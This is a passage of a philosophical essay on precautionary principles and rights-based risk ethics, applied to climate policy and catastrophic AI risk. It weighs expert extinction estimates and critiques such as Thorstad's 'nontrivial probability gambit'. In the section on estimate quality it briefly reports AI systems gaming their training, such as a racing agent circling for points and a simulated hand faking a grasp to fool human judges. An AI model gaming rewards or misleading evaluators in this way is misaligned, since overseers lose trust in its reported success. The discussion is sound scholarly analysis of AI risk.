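Sunstein's best-known objection to strong precautionary principles is that regulation and inaction both carry risks, so a principle against risk forbids both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that most versions apply only to severe dangers. That reply does not help a rights-based principle much, because ordinary activities can also kill. Driving to work, for example, imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians. If a right to life included a right against every such risk, it would forbid driving and almost everything else people do.

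In *Risk and Rights* (2012), the philosopher Klaus Steigleder tries to solve this problem within a theory of rights. He first explains how imposing a risk on someone can wrong them even if no harm follows. Smith picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, aims it at Jones and pulls the trigger. The pistol turns out to be empty, so Jones was never in danger, but Smith still acted wrongly, because a reasonable person would have had to assume that it might be loaded. Like Roser, Steigleder judges the act by the evidence available at the time. He also uses "risk" for cases with and without known probabilities, because he thinks the basic moral questions are the same.

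Steigleder argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason, but also a limited right to act in ways that impose risks. He therefore holds that some risks are generally permitted, because banning them would restrict freedom too much, and others are generally prohibited, because they endanger people too much.

Some permitted risks involve only modest harm, or harm that the person responsible can fully compensate for. In Steigleder's example, one may drink coffee over a borrowed book if one can replace it, but not if it is a first edition of Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* with a dedication to the owner's grandfather. Other permitted risks involve grave harm to single individuals that the agent can reliably prevent by taking care. Steigleder counts careful driving among these, though he admits this is controversial.

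All other risks are prohibited unless there is a sufficient reason to impose them. One such reason is that the people affected have given informed and voluntary consent, as before dangerous surgery. Another is that more fundamental rights are at stake, as when someone endangers another person's property to save a life. A third is that the risk belongs to a social practice that protects everyone's rights better than the alternatives would. For example, criminal courts sometimes convict innocent people, but a society without courts would protect rights less well. In this third case, Steigleder requires society to support those who are harmed, as far as possible.

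Steigleder's account avoids forbidding everything, yet it doesn't let mere convenience outweigh a right, since the driver's freedom is itself a right. But it replaces a clear threshold with judgements about which harms are moderate, which risks are controllable and which reasons are sufficient. The driving example shows how hard these judgements are, because each careful driver can be nearly certain of not killing anyone, yet with millions of drivers some deaths are practically certain. Steigleder does recognise cumulative risks in the case of exhaust fumes, where one car has no relevant effect on health but many together do. He thinks such risks call for regulation as well as individual restraint.

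Steigleder also treats catastrophic risks as a separate category, which Roser rejected. He thinks a risk that could harm a great many people is generally prohibited even if it seems controllable, and that measures against catastrophic risks should err on the side of doing too much. Rights alone do not easily explain this, because a pedestrian's right to life is as strong as that of someone who would die with a million others. If the number of victims strengthens the case for precaution, the extent of the damage matters after all, and Roser can ask again why the response should not simply grow with it.

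A further difficulty is that climate policies meant to protect rights can also endanger them. Steigleder and colleagues acknowledge that rights-based approaches to risk have a "problematic tendency to prohibit all risk impositions". They also argue that nobody yet knows in enough detail what a working carbon-free global energy system would look like or how to build it in time. If the transition interrupts energy supplies or slows development in poor countries, it may itself threaten people's rights. This undermines Caney's premise that emissions can be cut without depriving anyone of their human rights. Giving rights priority over other goods then does not settle the choice, and policymakers have to compare how likely and how serious the violations are on each side.

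### How the 2017 and 2020 arguments fit together

Roser's two arguments are compatible. The 2017 article denies that a lack of probabilities is a reason for special caution, but it also rejects expected utility theory where that theory leaves out rights. The 2020 chapter takes up this second point and bases the case for caution on what is at stake rather than on what people do not know. A well-established 1 per cent chance of poisoning a village therefore calls for precaution just as a poorly understood one does. Uncertainty still matters in Rechnitzer's principle only because governments may not use it as an excuse for doing nothing.

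The combination works less well if rights have absolute importance. Two policies will almost never carry the same risk to rights, so even a one-in-a-billion difference in that risk would decide between them, and all other costs and benefits would matter only in the rare case of a tie. Policymakers could still use probabilities to compare threats to rights, but never to conclude that a threat was too unlikely to justify the cost of preventing it. This fits poorly with Roser's insistence in 2017 that policymakers should use the probabilities they have.

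If rights have very high but limited importance, a tiny reduction in the risk to them does not justify a large sacrifice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure requires giving up 1 million units of luxury goods and halves the chance that 10,000 people lose their drinking water, and that each such loss counts as much as 50,000 units. If the chance falls from 2 to 1 per cent, the measure prevents 100 expected losses, worth 5 million units, and is justified. If the chance falls from 0.002 to 0.001 per cent, it prevents a tenth of one expected loss, worth 5,000 units, and is not justified. Strict priority for rights would require the measure in both cases.

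This version uses probabilities as the 2017 article recommends and still gives rights special weight, but Roser's own objection about continuity applies to it. Access to water is a matter of degree too, and someone just below the threshold is hardly worse off than someone just above it. A defender can answer that the threshold marks where other people's duties begin, so crossing it matters even when the difference in welfare is tiny. That answer requires an independent account of what those duties are and where they begin.

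## Applying the arguments to catastrophic risk from advanced AI

Roser names AI risks among the subjects he works on, alongside climate justice and animal ethics. In May 2023 he organised a public talk called "Artificial Intelligence: should we panic?", given by a machine learning scientist from a Swiss AI safety company, according to the University of Fribourg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He also wrote a 2026 book with two co-authors, which Publishers Weekly's *All the Lives You Can Change* describes as showing Christians how to do as much good as they can. The book covers AI safety and draws on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and careful reasoning to find the best ways of helping others. Roser and his co-authors write that a Christian "might very reasonably conclude" that God is calling her to work against human extinction, even if she trusts that it may never happen,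 in a passage quoted in Thing of Things' *Christians and effective altruism*. The reviewer there is unconvinced, and suspects that they borrowed their priorities from secular effective altruists and looked for Christian arguments afterwards.

That passage is about whether to work against extinction, not how to reason about its probability. Roser comes closer to the second question in his chapter of *Effective Altruism and Religion*, an open-access volume he edited with Riedener and Huppenbauer. He encourages Christians to learn from how effective altruists form beliefs, including their use of quantitative tools and forecasting research. This fits the 2017 article well, but the chapter is about Christian altruism. Applying his arguments on precaution to AI means extending them, and Roser might not accept every step.

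Michael Aird's forum post on risk and uncertainty, which draws heavily on Roser's article, partly extends the argument from climate policy to extreme risks. One of its examples is the probability that a nuclear war would cause human extinction. Aird agrees with Roser that an ideal decision-maker would use whatever probabilities they have. He also cites Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a book on global catastrophes, on the possible danger of ignoring threats just because nobody has a firm probability for them.

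Aird also discusses threats that nobody has thought of yet, which are a serious worry with a technology this new. Aird thinks they make estimates less trustworthy but do not call for a different way of deciding, while granting that nobody can have a probability for something that has never occurred to them. This limits Roser's claim that people almost always have probabilities, but less than one might expect, because someone who cannot list every way AI might cause a catastrophe can still ask how likely AI is to cause one.

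### How well grounded the estimates are

Many people have answered that question with a number. *AI Risk* (2025), a report by Christians for Impact, on whose board Roser sits, collects some of their answers. The surveys it draws on date from 2022 and 2023.

| Who | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 3,000 AI researchers (2023) | Existential catastrophe from advanced AI | 5–10% (median, depending on the wording) |
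| Risk specialists (2022) | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Risk specialists (2022) | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters (2022) | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters (2022) | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Estimates from well-known individuals vary far more. The computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the chance of an existential catastrophe below 0.01 per cent, Yoshua Bengio at 20 per cent, Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 50 per cent, and Jan Leike, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, at 10 to 90 per cent.

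These numbers are all stated degrees of belief. The tournament's organisers suggest several reasons why the two groups stayed so far apart. Specialists may give too much weight to the dangers they study, and people who worry most about those dangers may be more likely to become specialists. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions with plenty of historical data, and may do worse on long-term questions with little. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Showing that faster progress makes catastrophe more likely would take a further argument.

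Climate probabilities also depend largely on expert judgement, as Gardiner observed. But climate scientists have a physical theory of warming and can check their models against a long temperature record, and Katzav doubts that even this is enough for probabilities. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system's abilities would lead to a catastrophe, and there are no past cases to count. The available evidence comes from much smaller failures. Christians for Impact describe a system that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to hit the same targets for points, without finishing the race. Another system was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robotic hand, but learned to hold the hand in front of the ball so that it looked to human judges like a grasp. These cases show that training can produce behaviour nobody intended, but they are much weaker evidence that a more capable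 system would kill people on a large scale.

So the AI estimates have worse epistemic credentials than the climate ones. On the 2017 argument this is still no reason to ignore them.

### Whether such estimates should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, examines three ways to estimate a probability. Insurers can count past accidents, but no class of past events resembles extinction through AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from what they know about asteroids, but nobody has a comparable model for AI. The remaining method is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting figures as little more than hunches expressed as numbers.

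They add that a good forecasting record is no help with very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 50 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance, and none of them happens. The probability of this result is about 60 per cent if the estimates are right, and 99.5 per cent if the true chances are a hundred times lower. The forecaster's record would therefore look good even if the estimates were a hundred times too high.

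Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of speculative beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They recommend policies that make sense across the whole range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society, and expect its effects to unfold over decades. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species. Their main recommendation against catastrophic risks is resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. This fits their earlier advice, because a power grid that can withstand cyberattacks is useful even if AI never threatens anyone's survival.

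Roser could reply that a government implicitly relies on a probability even if it refuses to state one. If it rejects a measure whose only benefit is to make an AI catastrophe less likely, it acts as if the catastrophe were too unlikely to justify the measure. The requirement that a policy must help even if the risk is negligible would exclude such a measure even if the chance of catastrophe were 10 per cent. Roser objects that maximin wastes information, and this requirement does the same, except that here the result is too little caution. He seems to have the better argument on this point.

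His reply is weaker if the estimates are biased, because his comparison with the visually impaired pilot assumes that what she sees is blurred but roughly in the right place. If the specialists' figures are too high because worried people become specialists, asking more specialists will not help, and policymakers can correct the figures only by making another judgement that is just as hard to check. The 2017 argument also does not settle how a minister who is right to believe in a 5 per cent chance can justify that figure to citizens who reject it but pay for the precaution. But governments set interest rates and go to war on contested judgements about the future, and few people think they should act only on beliefs nobody can reasonably reject.

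### When the estimates agree on a decision

How much the spread of estimates matters depends on the measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precaution costs 1 and halves the chance of a loss of 1000. If *p* is the chance of the loss without the precaution, the expected saving is

½ × *p* × 1000 = 500*p*.

The precaution has positive expected value if 500*p* is more than 1, that is, if *p* is above 0.2 per cent. The expected saving is 5 if *p* is 1 per cent and 50 if *p* is 10 per cent. Policymakers whose estimates range from 1 to 10 per cent therefore agree on the decision, although they disagree tenfold about the risk. If their estimates range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, they disagree on the decision too, because at 0.1 per cent the expected saving is only 0.5.

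Both groups in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction above 0.2 per cent, so both would take this precaution, while LeCun would not. But the two groups' agreement depends on the assumption that the precaution halves the risk. If it reduces the risk by only a tenth, it saves 100*p* and is worth taking only if *p* is above 1 per cent. The specialists, at 3 per cent, would still take it, but the superforecasters, at 0.38 per cent, would not. How well safety measures would work is poorly understood. Christians for Impact, who want more people to work on the problem, concede that its tractability is unclear in practice.

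When the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, Roser's view suggests weighting each by how well the evidence supports it. Suppose a policymaker considers only two figures, 0.1 and 10 per cent, and is 98 per cent confident in the lower one. The weighted average is 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 10, or about 0.3 per cent, so the original precaution, which halves the risk, is worth taking after all. It would be worth taking even if the higher figure had a weight of only slightly more than 1 per cent. This makes the decision look suspiciously easy, since almost anyone can be persuaded to give a frightening estimate that much weight.

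### Small probabilities without new evidence

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises this kind of reasoning in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. His target is longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is one of today's main moral priorities. Thorstad thinks longtermism depends on bold claims that are initially implausible and lack sufficient evidence, including the claim that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk that people can tractably reduce. Some longtermists reply that such a claim deserves at least a small probability, and that a small probability is enough when so much is at stake. Thorstad calls this reply the "nontrivial probability gambit". He cites as an example the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who argues that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation.

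Thorstad objects that anyone can make up claims with enormous stakes. His example is a future in which all people spend their lives bound and listening to endless Christmas carols. He would happily give this a probability below 10^−100, and nobody would respond by inventing an equally unlikely cheerful future. Most such claims must be very improbable, because the probabilities of incompatible claims cannot add up to more than 1. For example, at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1 per cent each. Thorstad concludes that a bold claim has a trivial probability by default, and that anyone who wants to give it a higher one needs to argue for it.

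The gambit also becomes weaker when an argument uses it repeatedly. Some very high estimates of the value of preventing extinction assume that existential risk is now 10 to 20 per cent per century, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years or more. They also assume an enormous future population. In a hypothetical case where three independent claims each have a 1 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

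Roser's demand that beliefs match the evidence rules out the crudest form of the gambit, in which someone picks a figure of 1 per cent because it is large enough to win the argument. Such a figure is not an epistemic probability. The policymaker in the example needs a reason to give the 10 per cent estimate any weight. Roser would accept that leading AI researchers hold it as a reason, since he counts even the tone in which scientists discuss a danger as evidence. The future of endless carols lacks this support because no researcher believes in it.

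But this demand does not determine which probability thin evidence supports. Thorstad could accept everything Roser says about epistemic probability and still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion. Chappell replies to Thorstad that reasonable people differ about which claims are implausible before anyone has argued for them, and that Thorstad cannot treat his own starting point as the default. For example, Chappell thinks it is wildly overconfident to assume that interstellar colonisation could not happen within the next two thousand years. People who start with very different estimates can end up close together if they have plenty of evidence, but here they have little. Roser cannot offer a neutral starting point by treating all outcomes as equally probable, because he rejects that principle. Thorstad's arithmetic has a related weakness, since the number of incompatible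 claims depends on how finely one divides up the future.

The objection is strongest when a precaution is worth taking only if the future contains 10³⁰ people or more, because several bold claims then have to be true together. The invented precaution requires only that the loss be a thousand times its cost and the chance be above 0.2 per cent. That chance is far above the levels below which people have proposed ignoring small probabilities, which Thorstad gives as around one in 100,000 for the Marquis de Condorcet and one in a million for Émile Borel. Thorstad could still fairly ask for evidence that the chance is as high as 0.2 per cent. Researchers' opinions and misbehaving game-playing systems are some evidence, but they fall well short of the extended and rigorous argument he wants.

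### Rights against AI risks

An argument from rights doesn't need the astronomical numbers, because about eight billion people are alive now and have a right not to be killed. If they all faced the risk of extinction, the expected number of deaths would be about 30 million at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent and 240 million at the specialists' 3 per cent.

Caney's point that the affluent benefit from emissions while the poor bear most of the danger applies only partly to AI. AI developers and their investors do not simply shift the danger onto others, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too. The stronger objection is that other people never agreed to the risk. An engineer, like Rechnitzer's mountaineer, may risk death for a chance of something wonderful, but may not take that risk on behalf of strangers. Christians for Impact's list of reckless motives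 for building AI includes the wish for a superhuman AI that makes its creator biologically immortal, which has to be built before the creator dies, whatever the risk to everyone else. Using a chatbot is not consent to a risk of extinction, and many people have never used one. A vote in one country would not be enough either, because the danger extends to people who cannot vote there.

Steigleder also allows some risks to be imposed without consent when doing so protects rights better, and developers could appeal to the diseases that AI may help to cure. This is a serious reason, but it justifies the risk only if there is no safer way to get the cures. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has already advanced biology without being a general intelligence. If safer development were slower, some people would die waiting for a treatment. Their deaths matter, but it is doubtful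 that they have a right to a treatment nobody has invented in the way that everyone has a right not to be killed.

If rights were absolute, Thorstad's problem would return, because any AI policy could conceivably lead to a violation of rights. A ban, for instance, might require intrusive surveillance or leave the technology to a dictatorship. Rechnitzer would raise the standard of evidence until the advice became consistent, but it is hard to say how an AI catastrophe would rank on the scale she takes from Steel. Researchers have seen systems pursue the wrong goal in games and simulations, so the mechanism is more than hypothetical, but nobody has shown that it can cause a catastrophe. Roser probably does not regard rights as absolute. In his chapter on Christianity, he calls it hardly controversial that people should sometimes break moral constraints to achieve good results, and mentions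 the midwives in Exodus who lied to Pharaoh to help the Israelites. If rights can be outweighed, policymakers again need to know roughly how likely the catastrophe is.

The rights argument also covers some future people. Herrler's reasoning applies equally to people who would be born under a permanent dictatorship that AI made possible, but not to people whom extinction would prevent from existing. On this view, extinction wrongs the people it kills, and the loss of all later generations must matter for some other reason, if it matters at all.

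Roser's co-editor Stefan Riedener, who includes AI among the existential risks in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021), offers a reason to prevent human extinction that does not depend on how many people the future might contain. As Roser and colleagues summarise his argument, human-caused extinction would be a prideful failure to fulfil the role that God gave humanity, and people without religious beliefs can reach a similar view by appealing to human dignity. However, this reason does not rest on what anyone is owed. Someone who considers only rights has little reason to think a disaster that kills everyone is much worse than one that leaves a few thousand survivors.
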